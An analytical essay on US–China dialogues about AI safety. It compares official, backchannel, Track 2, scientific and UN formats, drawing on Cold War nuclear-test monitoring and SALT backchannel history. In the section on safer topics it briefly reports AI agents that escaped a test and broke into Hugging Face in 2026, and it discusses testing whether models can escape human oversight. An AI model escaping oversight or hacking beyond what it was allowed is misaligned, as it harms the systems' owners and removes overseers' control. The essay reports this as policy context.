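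In October 1985 Yevgeny Velikhov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, told the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel that the Soviet government would let foreigners place seismometers around its main nuclear test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Velikhov had taken part in the Pugwash discussions, so those earlier meetings had at least helped create these contacts. At a workshop in Moscow the following May, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) presented a plan for Soviet and American scientists to run seismic stations around both countries' main test sites. The NRDC, an American environmental group, had no authority to negotiate for the United States.

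The NRDC and the Academy signed an agreement on 28 May 1986, six days after Cochran's presentation. The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks, and its seismologists set up the first station on 9 July. Two more followed by the end of August, each about 200 kilometres from the test site. *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987) calls the project the largest privately funded scientific exchange between the two countries up to that time.

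### Who gave permission

Velikhov was a government insider who had advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on advanced weapons and was close to Gorbachev. According to Cochran, Velikhov already had government approval for the basic idea when he signed. Von Hippel and colleagues recall strong opposition to the project in the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, and Hoffman (2010) reports in *The Glasnost tours* that the military strongly opposed it.

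A party resolution gave the Soviet half of this "unofficial" project formal permission and a state mandate on 9 July, the day the Americans set up the first station. The CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986) put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side and instructed the Foreign Ministry to tell the Americans that the Soviet government supported the agreement. It also ordered the propaganda department to arrange an interview in the newspaper Pravda and a television report from one of the stations.

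Washington licensed the export of the equipment in little more than a week, but it obstructed the return visits. When the NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists to choose sites in Nevada that September, officials delayed their visas, then required them to watch a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX before they could see the proposed sites. CORRTEX is an American device that estimates the size of an explosion from the speed of its shock wave.

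Reagan wanted Moscow to accept CORRTEX to check compliance with an existing limit on the size of nuclear tests. Soviet officials thought it would be unreliable if a country cheated, and did not let the Soviet seismologists attend the demonstration. The seismologists therefore got only seven days in the United States, and the two teams met in California to choose the Nevada sites from slides, rock samples and maps. This angered Cochran, who accused the administration of using the seismologists for propaganda. The Soviet side had also planned its publicity from the start.

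Moscow also restricted the monitoring. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, a military official flew to each station a few days before every explosion and sealed the instruments. At first the stations were off about half the time, because the American team had trouble getting back to restart them. Cochran thought the project could still achieve its main aim of demonstrating that instruments could reveal secret tests. The shutdowns were also useful because they gave the NRDC formal notice of Soviet tests, which Moscow had never before announced in advance.

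The Soviet state could also refuse Velikhov. In February 1987 he asked to show Americans the laser site at Sary Shagan, where the Pentagon claimed Moscow had weapons that could attack satellites. The Central Committee turned him down within a week, after its staff warned that visitors would realise how old the equipment was. Velikhov took Americans there in 1989, and von Hippel found lasers comparable to ordinary industrial ones.

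### What the measurements changed

The stations helped with a technical dispute about whether Moscow was cheating. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which neither country had ratified, limited tests to 150 kilotons. Seismic waves lose less energy in the rock beneath the Kazakh test site than beneath Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked larger from a distance than an American one of the same size. American officials had not corrected enough for this and accused Moscow of breaking the limit.

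A station in Kazakhstan could measure how much energy seismic waves lost on the way from Nevada by recording the signal from an American explosion whose size Washington knew. Waves going in the opposite direction lose the same amount, so specialists could use the result to correct their estimates of the size of Soviet tests recorded in Nevada. Cochran reported that preliminary data were consistent with Soviet compliance, though he acknowledged that other scientists' analyses had already undermined the accusation of Soviet violations.

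The data also helped in judging whether a much stricter ban could be verified. Three American seismologists had calculated in 1986 that forty stations, twenty-five of them inside the Soviet Union, could detect tests down to about one kiloton, even if the tester muffled the blast in a large underground cavity. They assumed sites with little background noise and rock that carried high-frequency waves well, and the first measurements in Kazakhstan fitted both assumptions.

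On 8 August 1986, Representative Edward Markey held up the first recording from Kazakhstan on the House floor. Von Hippel and colleagues write that the House immediately voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton, provided the Soviet Union continued its own moratorium. They credit the project with reviving support in Congress for a test ban. They took part in the project, so they have an interest in that explanation, and some members would surely have voted for a halt anyway. Still, Markey's use of the recording shows that it entered the debate.

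The vote did not stop American testing. *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018) describes unreliable monitoring as both a cause of distrust and a pretext for delay. Better instruments could ease the distrust but could not persuade an administration that wanted to keep testing for other reasons. Congress set conditions for ending American tests only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

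Official talks followed the private agreement, but the reason is less clear. The Los Angeles Times' *It's Encouraging* noted at the time that Moscow approved the NRDC's project shortly before the two governments agreed in principle to discuss verification. The project put Americans beside a Soviet test site in 1986, and in 1988 each government measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The private agreement depended on Gorbachev, who already wanted a test ban and whose own decision to stop testing had given Moscow a reason to admit the Americans.

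### The channel that bypassed the negotiators

Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, attended the 1962 Cambridge conference, according to Brennan's list of participants. In February 1969, as President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, he began a very different kind of dialogue, private talks with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. Both men had their leaders' authority, so the talks were a backchannel from the start.

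The formal Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki that November. Gerard Smith, who headed the US arms control agency, led the American delegation. The talks stalled over what to limit. Moscow wanted to begin with a separate agreement on missile defences, while Washington also wanted limits on offensive missiles, which the Soviet Union was building quickly.

Kissinger and Dobrynin worked on a compromise from January 1971, and the two governments announced it on 20 May. Negotiators would concentrate on a treaty limiting missile defences but agree on some limits on offensive weapons at the same time. Smith complained in his memoir, *Doubletalk*, that he learned of the deal only just before the announcement. In early May his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, had raised with him a version of the proposal Kissinger and Dobrynin were discussing. Smith did not know about their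 discussions, so he had to respond to a proposal whose history the Soviets knew better than he did.

The secrecy let Kissinger and Dobrynin trade concessions without first defending each one to their own bureaucracies. It also deprived Kissinger of specialists who might have noticed that he had left unclear whether the limits on offensive weapons would cover missiles on submarines, a large part of both arsenals. Smith's delegation then had to argue for including those missiles, and Kissinger returned to the question in secret talks with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in April 1972. Nixon and Brezhnev signed a treaty on missile defences and a temporary agreement on offensive weapons in Moscow that May.

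The backchannel therefore began before the formal talks and broke their deadlock, but the delegations still had to turn a short political bargain into detailed agreements. Jake Sullivan's channel with Wang Yi was less secretive, since both governments announced its first meeting. An envoy who kept technical staff out of AI talks would run a greater risk than Kissinger did, because terms like "loss of control" and "serious incident" are less familiar than a submarine missile and can mean different things to two people who believe they have agreed.

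### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The American and Soviet governments owned the nuclear weapons they discussed. Kennedy could order a halt to American tests, and Gorbachev ordered a halt to Soviet ones. Private companies, however, develop most of the leading American AI systems. If a president promised China that these companies would not build a certain kind of system, the president would need either their consent or a law to enforce the promise. Beijing would also be making promises about systems that companies build and run.

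Unofficial talks on AI could be more useful than the Soviet–American scientists' talks in one respect. Some of the people who have signed the AI scientists' statements work for leading developers, which could change a safety test or delay a release without waiting for a treaty. The scientists at Pugwash could not decide how an army locked its warheads, and the NRDC could not stop nuclear tests itself. The signatories would still have to persuade their employers, who might fear losing business to a less careful competitor. Governments could also obstruct the work, since even the NRDC needed an export licence and visas.

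Verification is harder for AI than it was for nuclear tests. Instruments in other countries can record the tremors from an underground explosion. The American and Soviet governments argued about how to tell explosions from earthquakes, but they agreed on the physics and could collect more data. Training a dangerous AI model produces no such signal. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the picture won't show which model is running inside or what it can do.

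The American seismologists also knew where to put their instruments, in three stations around a test site that the Soviet Union could not move. A developer can copy an AI model to another building or country, however, so watching one data centre would not rule out that someone was running the model elsewhere.

The closest AI counterpart to the black box, a sealed seismometer, may be a monitoring mechanism built into computer chips, which the scientists who met in Venice in 2024 wanted researchers to study. The black box appealed to Khrushchev because it recorded ground motion and needed few visits from foreigners. Even so, the Soviet military had the instruments near Semipalatinsk switched off during its own tests. A chip that recorded how a company trained its models could reveal far more, including commercial secrets, and the company might object before either government did.

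## How the formats compare in participants, topics and risks

A monitoring chip would need engineers to design it, companies to install it and governments to agree on who may read its records. Each of the main US–China dialogues on AI has lacked at least one of these groups. The table compares seven formats.

| Format | Participants | Confidentiality | Output | Deniability | Resilience to political shocks |
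|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track 1 | Serving officials who speak for their governments | Private talks, public readouts | Commitments and working channels | None | Low: governments suspend talks in protest, and new leaders may let them lapse |
| Backchannel | A few envoys whom the leaders trust | Very high | Political bargains that officials turn into detailed agreements | Possible, but only by concealing the truth | Mixed: can get around a diplomatic deadlock, but depends on a few people |
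| Track 1.5 | Experts, with some officials in a personal capacity | Usually hides who said what | Ideas that officials can take back to their ministries | Partial | Mixed: either government can keep its officials away |
| Expert Track 2 | Scholars and former officials | Private, sometimes with a published text | Glossaries, crisis scenarios, memos and recommendations | Full | High so far |
| Scientists' dialogue | Researchers, with some company staff and policy specialists | Private discussion, public statement | Signed proposals | Full for governments, none for the signatories | High so far, but only since 2023 |
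| Company meeting | Developers' staff, often with outside experts | Very high, to protect trade secrets | Better understanding, and possibly changes in a company's own practice | Full for governments | Unclear, because few meetings are known |
| Multilateral forum | Many governments, often with companies and scientists | Public speeches, private drafting | Declarations, scientific reports and standards | None for a text that a government endorses | High for the forum, but either power can send junior staff |

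### What each format gives up

Official talks have the most authority, so cancelling them is also the most effective way for a government to protest. Few people in Washington would notice if Beijing cancelled an expert seminar. The expert dialogues have probably lasted partly because less depends on them. They could become more fragile if officials began to rely on them, because many of the Chinese participants work for institutions close to the state that could stop them from attending.

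Participants in Track 2 talks can raise an idea at little risk because their governments are free to disown it, but for the same reason the other side can't count on it. Track 2 is therefore useful for testing whether a proposal is worth making, but officials still have to make it. After the 2024 Geneva session, Karman Lucero argued in Project Syndicate that AI is too broad for one comprehensive treaty. He expected more from several narrow bargains, which the two countries would pursue through both official and unofficial talks.

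A 2024 article in China-US Focus predicted that the most productive talks on military AI would continue to be unofficial ones focused on practice rather than principles. This is plausible if "productive" means that the participants learn something, as they do from a crisis simulation, but experts can't put what they learn into a navy's operating rules.

Participants speak more candidly in private, but outsiders then have less information for judging the talks. Company staff have the strongest reasons for secrecy, and outsiders know the least about their meetings. The scientists' signed statements are a compromise between privacy and openness.

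### Running an unofficial meeting

Guest and colleagues based their advice to organisers on past scientific meetings, handbooks on Track 2 diplomacy and their own work on AI policy. Besides Pugwash, they looked at the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed the hazards of genetic engineering. They admit they had little experience of AI safety dialogues.

Guest and colleagues want participants to behave like researchers working on a shared problem, because negotiators tend to defend positions. Technical questions help because they more often have a right answer. If the whole group gets stuck, a smaller one may do better. They cite Track 2 specialist Peter Jones, who suggests that Indian and Pakistani submariners might get past a deadlock because they have had similar experiences.

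A facilitator can also point out what the participants don't notice about themselves. Jones once ran a meeting at which each side thought its own country's politics were messy and the other's were orderly, so each was waiting for the other to act first. The deadlock ended when he pointed this out. Americans and Chinese could easily make the same mistake. For example, an American who knows that many agencies are fighting over AI policy in Washington may still imagine that Beijing has a single plan.

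Participants should also know how little influence some of their counterparts have. Otherwise, when a scientist argues for caution and their company then acts recklessly, the others may feel deceived.

Organisers have to decide whether to invite people from other countries. Guest and colleagues generally favour it, because a wider group makes the meeting feel less like a contest between two powers and makes attendance easier to defend at home. But a larger group will find it harder to agree, and many of the obvious guests come from American allies. Of the ten countries that had published the most AI research, all but China, India and the United States itself were clearly US allies. Even with guests from several countries, the meeting may look to the Chinese delegates like a gathering of the United States and its allies.

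A neutral host can help, and Guest and colleagues suggest Singapore or Switzerland, which have fairly good relations with both the US and China. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has contributors from the Chinese companies Huawei and Ant Group, as well as from Fudan University and Japan's AI Safety Institute. An American developer would probably find it much harder to explain a private meeting with Huawei than a scientific exchange organised by Singapore's government institute.

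Some of the advice doesn't suit every dialogue. Guest and colleagues recommend spending little time on military uses of AI, because national security encourages zero-sum thinking. They were writing mainly for technical experts worried about systems that escape human control. The Brookings–Tsinghua group has to discuss military uses because it wants to prevent a war that begins with an AI accident.

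Guest and colleagues also warn that a safety meeting can make participants more eager to develop powerful AI. To explain why AI might cause a catastrophe, a speaker has to explain how powerful it could become, and a listener may then want to build it first. They have seen people react this way, although they call the evidence anecdotal.

### Summits and the United Nations

Multilateral forums bring American and Chinese officials together without either government having to ask for a meeting. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, spoke at the opening session about human control of AI and a stronger voice for developing countries. China and the United States signed the summit's Bletchley Declaration, which calls for more research on the safety of the most advanced systems. In March 2024, China was one of more than 120 countries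 that co-sponsored an American resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024).

Texts with so many sponsors tend to be general, but the gatherings have other uses. At later summits, the Chinese company Zhipu signed safety commitments in Seoul, and Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA in Paris. Chinese speakers have also used the World Economic Forum in Davos to signal their views. One of China's seven most senior officials warned there in early 2025 against unrestrained competition in AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). A year later, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called there for official US–China talks to resume, *AI Safety in China* reported.

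The largest forum was the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first AI forum to bring together all 193 member states with companies, campaigners and scientists. Organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments gave top priority to "capacity-building", meaning help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to develop AI, while most other groups ranked safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

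The session also heard the first report of a forty-member UN scientific panel, which Yoshua Bengio chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. With about 90 per cent between them, the two governments could settle a great deal without anyone else, but the other 191 member states would have to live with the result, so they have good reason to want a say.

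Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

At a closed session on 23 July about the summer's meetings, some specialists saw the UN dialogue as the first real chance for developing countries to shape the rules, while others found the discussion abstract. The specialists doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving models that anyone can download. They also agreed that any forum would have better prospects if the United States took part.

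Other international bodies include only one of the two powers. The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had lunch with the heads of American and European AI companies in France in June. On 16 July, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Lingua Sinica's *China and 28 Nations Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil among the members and notes that no major Western economy joined. According to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), WAICO concentrates on infrastructure and skills for developing countries, and operates alongside the UN process instead of within it.

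The US has its own group, Pax Silica, which works on supply chains for chips and AI and had 24 signatories after its June summit. Several people at the July discussion feared that WAICO and Pax Silica would together encourage countries to see AI governance as a choice between two camps.

A two-party format suits problems that involve secrets. A warning about a runaway AI agent may reveal how an unreleased model works, and neither government would want the other 191 UN member states to read it. Two duty offices can also agree on a procedure much faster than a UN conference can, and they don't need a text vague enough for every country to accept.

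The US and China can't control what happens in other countries. Terrorists could use an AI model from a third country, or order DNA from a company there that doesn't screen its customers. Only a wider agreement could cover those cases. A UN session can also go ahead when the two governments aren't talking to each other, and the UN's scientific panel gives both of them evidence that neither produced alone. Bilateral and UN talks can also be held in sequence. For example, Sun Chenghao would take the two countries' principle on nuclear weapons to the UN and the other nuclear powers.

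### Two counts of unofficial dialogues

In May 2024 Concordia AI counted eight dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. In September 2026 Kimmel cited a Concordia AI count of twelve. The two figures may not measure the same thing, so the number of dialogues may not have grown by half.

The count of eight includes both Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues. It covers China's dialogues with any Western country, so some may have had no American participants. Concordia AI seems to have counted each series of meetings once, because it describes the scientists' dialogue, IDAIS, as one dialogue that had met twice.

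Kimmel doesn't break down the twelve. He calls them "Track IIs", which may or may not include Track 1.5. He mentions them while describing what US and Chinese experts had done since the official talks of 2024, but also calls them dialogues between China and the West. Only four are new if twelve is the total since 2022, but the total could be as high as twenty if all twelve began after the Geneva session.

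Concordia AI's earlier description of the participants is more useful than either total. In 2024, most participants in the unofficial dialogues were specialists in foreign policy or military affairs, with fewer scientists and company staff, and few experts in fields such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. The shortage of biosecurity experts matters because the Asia Society and Kimmel both now recommend biological misuse as one of the best subjects for official talks. Only two of the eight dialogues were mainly about the safety of the most advanced AI systems.

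### Subjects that are safer to discuss

Experts can do harm by telling each other too much, and Guest and Williams distinguish two kinds of leak. "Proliferation" is the spread of knowledge that helps others build AI systems with dangerous abilities. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" is revealing how capable a country's systems already are, against its government's wishes.

Proliferation is hard to avoid because knowledge about safety often makes AI more useful too. For example, developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the models less likely to cause harm. The same training makes them better at following orders, including military ones. A Chinese laboratory that learned an improved method at a safety meeting could use it for either purpose.

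The choice of topic can reveal AI capabilities. If an engineer mentions that her company has started testing whether its model can help design a virus, listeners may conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the model has become good enough at biology to worry the company. A government that learns its rival is weak in some area could act more aggressively or attack the weak point.

It is less clear whether such leaks would speed up an AI race. If each country overestimates the other, accurate information might calm both. Guest and Williams cite two mathematical models with different results. In one, more information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, while in the other it does so only if a small lead greatly improves a competitor's chance of winning.

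Their advice is to stick to subjects that people can discuss usefully without secret information. The table gives some of their examples.

| Subject | Safer | Riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' safety practices | How to organise an outside audit | Audit details that reveal a model's design or training data |
| Regulation | Whether to have one AI regulator or several | Which dangers are most urgent, if the answer comes from unreleased models |
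| Safety research | Published findings, or ways to detect unusual behaviour | Methods that also make a model more useful |
| Testing | Whether a model could escape human oversight | Whether a model could help someone build a weapon |
| Keeping AI from third parties | When researchers should withhold results | How companies protect their model files |

To find out whether a model can help make a bioweapon, testers often try to bring out that ability, for example with extra training. A rival who learned their methods would also learn how to make a more dangerous model. Guest and Williams find it harder to imagine how a country could attack another with a model that escapes its controllers.

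They acknowledged that this kind of testing could still help someone build better AI agents. Their concern looks more serious now than it did in 2024. The agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in 2026 had escaped from a test, so the ability to escape oversight is hard to separate from the ability to hack. A dialogue that followed their advice today would need to discuss escape tests more carefully.

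Guest and Williams also recommend discussing how AI systems behave when they interact. Automated trading programs contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010 that no single owner could have prevented. Filters that block harmful requests are more awkward to discuss, because China requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". If an American explained how to block bomb-making instructions, the same methods might be used to block political criticism.

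Their advice covers only what people say in the meeting. They call for separate research on risks such as a participant's laptop being hacked in the hotel.

### Matching subjects to formats

Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, chose topics in a different way. They read more than forty important documents on AI from the two countries, including government policies and companies' own rules, and looked for concerns that appeared on both sides. They then dropped topics that were too sensitive or too closely tied to existing disputes, and suggested who should discuss the rest:

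- **Governments** should discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep them from terrorists and other non-state actors.
- **Standards bodies**, with governments and companies, should work on reliability and on how well systems withstand deliberate attempts to make them fail.
- **Industry groups** should bring in Chinese companies, especially to discuss how to show where a picture or text came from.
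- **Track 2 groups** should explore new approaches to safety that official policy has not yet caught up with.

This division fits the concerns of Guest and Williams. Private experts who discuss tests for dangerous capabilities might reveal something their government wants to keep secret. Officials can decide what to reveal and ask for something in return.

The documents show what institutions were willing to publish, so they are a reasonable place to look for common ground. But the same word can mean different things in two texts, as the experts found with *anquan*. The list also leaves out the most bitter disputes, which makes agreement look easier than it would be in a real meeting, as the argument over export controls in Geneva showed.

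Organisers also need to find the right people in Beijing. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the China specialist Matt Sheehan matches Chinese organisations to topics, though he warns that parts of his guide are informed speculation. Outsiders can't easily see the rivalries inside the Chinese bureaucracy.

### What thirteen experts thought was possible

Before the September 2026 summit, Kimmel surveyed two groups of experts about official talks: seven former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people from Track 2 or AI safety work. He took some of his twelve topics from Siddiqui and colleagues and others from news coverage of the planned dialogue. Each expert scored every topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility, the chance that official talks would make real progress on it, and on value in reducing serious risks.

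Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. The former officials rated only two topics as more than 50 per cent feasible: nuclear risk, on which the two governments had already agreed a statement, and using new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the problems more urgent.

When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four areas came out ahead:

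- the danger that AI could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on AI models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk.

Kimmel recommends starting with the first three, because specialists can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments mostly want the same thing. But his own results give a reason for caution, since the former officials rated only two topics as more than 50 per cent feasible, and neither was one of these three. The three reached the top of the combined list because people thought they mattered or because the Track 2 group was more hopeful. They are also closer to one promising subject than to three, because they overlap. A terrorist who uses AI to make a virus, for example, would belong under all of them.

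The difference between the groups could have several explanations. Former officials have watched Chinese counterparts walk out of talks or read from a script, so they may know better what can go wrong. They may also be too pessimistic, because their experience comes mostly from disputes in which the two countries wanted opposite things. People who choose to join Track 2 talks probably believed in cooperation before they started.

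The survey is too small to settle the matter. If one person in the group of six had given a 5 instead of a 2, the group's average would have been half a point higher on the 1-to-5 scale. Kimmel found the former officials through his own professional contacts, and the others through contacts and referrals, so neither group represents its field. No former Chinese official took part, although a topic is feasible only if Beijing agrees to discuss it. Kimmel also doesn't explain how he converted scores into percentages.

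The survey is stronger evidence that the two communities disagree than that either is right. Kimmel concludes that AI safety specialists need to explain themselves better to policymakers worn down by years of difficult talks. He also wants the governments to invite public comments before setting an agenda, as Washington did in 2026 for a new US–China trade board. This would take few resources and could bring in engineers whom neither diplomats nor Track 2 organisers know.

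### Objections to talking at all

Some Americans doubt that any of these formats is worthwhile. Ryan Hass said on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that he heard scepticism about Track 2 both in government and after leaving. Objections to official talks are often sharper because more is at stake.

Critics' first fear is that China will use talks to stall. Kimmel, who favours a dialogue, summarises their argument that Beijing has little reason to make concessions and that nothing changes while a negotiation drags on, which may suit China. But stalling only works if the United States postpones something in the meantime. Governments don't delay policy for a meeting of professors, and Washington tightened its chip export controls in October 2023, about a month before Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI. This doesn't rule out stalling, since officials may have quietly shelved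 other measures to protect the talks.

The United States might also prefer talk to action. Bessent said it was able to discuss AI safety "because we are in the lead". The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) thinks this attitude makes binding commitments unlikely soon, because a country that believes it is winning sees less need to accept limits. The institute still expects some agreement on keeping dangerous models away from non-state actors.

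Critics also expect China to use the dialogues to gather intelligence. They are probably right, and choosing topics carefully only partly reduces the risk. It may stop an engineer from describing an unreleased model, but it won't stop a spy from befriending her at dinner. The risk is greater for the American side, because Chinese participants tend to be closer to their state and American companies have more advanced technology to protect. That is a good reason to leave some engineers at home and brief the rest, but a weaker reason to exclude people such as the Americans at the Thailand talks, who want their ideas to reach Beijing.

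Another complaint is that talks make governments look responsible when they have done nothing. Kimmel agrees that either side might want an AI agreement mainly to make a summit document look better. Shared language can add to this false impression. When Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he may mean systems that don't harm their users, or Chinese technology that foreigners can't interfere with. Outsiders can avoid being misled by giving governments little credit for a joint phrase and more for an office with staff and a procedure. But voters may not look so closely, and could believe their leaders have dealt with a danger they have only discussed.

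Guest and Williams note that American policymakers sometimes complain of having to make concessions just to get China to attend official talks. If Washington gave up something important for talks with no clear purpose, critics of the talks would have a strong case. Unofficial dialogues largely avoid this problem because their organisers have no government concessions to offer, but Guest and colleagues warn that people who meet Chinese counterparts can look disloyal at home and lose the influence they hoped to use for safety.

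Many Chinese specialists distrust American motives too. In an article published by Tsinghua CISS, Xiao Qian describes how the suspicion has spread to AI security itself. American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, and Bessent has floated sanctions over claims that Chinese companies copied the abilities of American models by "distillation", which means training a model on another model's answers. China's trade ministry called such proposals hegemonic. *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao 2026), the Chinese version of the article, still supports the dialogue, arguing that it can help manage shared risks even though it can't end the rivalry.

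Kimmel answers the American critics in a similar way. He accepts many of their complaints about China's record, including that it has been slow to enforce past promises. He would leave export controls to economic talks and not expect agreement on censorship, so that the AI dialogue could deal with dangers to both countries. That separation will be hard to maintain while Bessent handles both the trade and AI talks.

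## Whether an official channel must come first

People who want the United States and China to talk about AI still disagree about the order. Someone who insists that official talks come first may mean any of three things:

- Experts can't usefully begin until their governments have a channel of their own.
- Experts can begin whenever they like, but they can't change policy until officials are talking too.
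- Neither side will believe the other's experts unless both governments privately confirm that they are listening.

Writers often treat these claims as one, although each needs different evidence. One useful expert meeting before any official talks would refute the claim that experts can't begin. Refuting the claim about policy would require tracing a government decision back to experts who had no official talks to inform. The claim about belief is the hardest to check, because governments rarely publish private assurances.

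"Official channel" can also mean either diplomatic relations in general or official talks on a particular subject. American and Chinese AI experts have always had the first, because their countries have embassies, telephone links and summits. The two governments held no official talks on AI until May 2024, and those talks then lapsed for two years. The Soviet and American scientists at Pugwash also came from countries with working embassies. The Oslo talks come closer to testing whether dialogue can work without diplomatic relations, since Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization did not recognise each other when the talks began. Most other cases show only what experts can do without official talks on their own subject, and reveal little about what would happen if Washington and Beijing broke off relations altogether.

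### Starting without the governments

The best reason to wait for an official channel is that the right people may not come without one. An engineer at an AI company has a career, trade secrets and perhaps a visa to protect, and her employer may want a sign of approval from Washington before she meets Chinese counterparts. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that American and Chinese researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet. She wants them to be able to take part without worrying that future travel or academic exchanges will become harder. Governments would have to provide much of that protection, because they issue visas.

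*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, makes a narrower argument. To "pace the frontier" means to slow the development of the most advanced AI so that work on controlling it can keep up. The think tank argues that important groups may ignore the idea until the American or Chinese government calls it a priority, or at least a possibility. But more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts of this kind, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it, though neither government had adopted the idea. The think tank also wants companies, campaigners and other countries to keep a dialogue going if the two governments refuse to engage. Its advice fits a more modest claim, that a government signal brings more people into the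 discussion.

In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison proposed starting with the leaders. They urged Biden and Xi to talk privately around the time of that November's summit near San Francisco. Each president would explain how he judged the dangers, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses of AI, and how it stopped its companies from exporting risks. The presidents would then create an advisory group of scientists, modelled on Track 2, to inform their next conversation. Formal negotiations would come later.

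Kissinger and Allison worried about speed, because arms control had taken decades and some experts expected machines to begin setting their own objectives within about five years. A conversation between presidents could also show the scientists which questions mattered most. But Kissinger and Allison's plan still puts outside experts ahead of negotiators, and they were confident in it partly because of their own discussions with scientists in both governments. Biden and Xi instead agreed to convene "government experts", according to the White House statement on the Geneva session.

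Experts can begin talks before officials do. Brookings and Tsinghua started their AI talks in October 2019, more than four years before the official talks in Geneva, and company staff and scientists met Chinese counterparts in 2023. The US–China nuclear dialogue is the clearest example of what such early talks can achieve. Washington sponsored it from 2004 because American and Chinese officials weren't discussing nuclear strategy with each other.

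Santoro and Gromoll (2020) recall in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* that Chinese participants came to the early rounds with stilted talking points. After three to five years, they became more willing to mention which questions Beijing was reviewing or debating. From the late 2000s, they regularly disagreed with one another in front of the Americans. Officers from China's nuclear missile force at first stayed away, then sat against the back wall and rarely spoke, and eventually joined the table and presented papers.

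The two sides also spent four or five years on basic concepts. Chinese participants understood "deterrence" as a form of blackmail, so they looked alarmed when an American talked about strengthening it. Santoro and Gromoll took part in many rounds and have some interest in judging the dialogue favourably, but these details are specific and unflattering to the early meetings. Official nuclear talks had still not begun when the dialogue stopped in 2019, so the experts would have learned none of this if they had waited for them.

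It is hard to find a specialist who argues that experts can't usefully start talks before governments do. The sharpest critics object to expert talks that never lead to official ones.

### Changing policy without official talks

Santoro is one of those critics. Two years after his favourable review with Gromoll, he wrote that reviving the unofficial nuclear talks would be "almost pointless" unless both sides made official talks the goal and felt some urgency about reaching it. He argued that without an official process, nobody could tell whether the experts had taken small steps towards one or had only run "talk shops". He also doubted that links between experts do much good when diplomacy fails. American and Russian nuclear experts had such links, but these neither prevented nor limited the collapse of relations between their countries.

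The history of the nuclear dialogue seems to support him. After a friendly summit between Obama and Xi in 2013, many Chinese participants said they would recommend that Beijing accept an American offer of official talks. *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, 2015) was subtitled "Time to Move to Track-1 Dialogue". Pacific Forum's *In Search of Organizing Principle* (2017) reported that the Americans were still complaining about China's refusals. The American side suspended the dialogue in 2019, partly because China would not move to official talks. China had also failed to host the 2018 and 2019 rounds in Beijing, and had been sending less senior people to Hawaii.

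However, the lack of an official channel may not have caused the failure. Chinese experts had explained that their country's arsenal was small and that secrecy helped it deter an attack. A government that believes this has reason to refuse official talks, no matter how good the experts' ideas are. Santoro's test is also partly circular, because if unofficial talks exist to bring about official ones, they count as a failure until the official ones begin. He still credits the nuclear dialogue with giving Washington information about Chinese thinking that it could hardly get elsewhere, and officials could use that information without negotiating.

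Whether experts need official talks depends on the kind of policy they want to change. A joint commitment, like the one Biden and Xi made in Lima in 2024, requires the two governments to be in contact, but a country can change its own practice after its experts hear a good argument abroad. The Chinese institutions that launched CnAISDA in February 2025 borrowed language from the IDAIS statements while no official AI talks were taking place. This is a small example because CnAISDA has no power over AI companies, but the ideas reached Chinese institutions without going through the American government.

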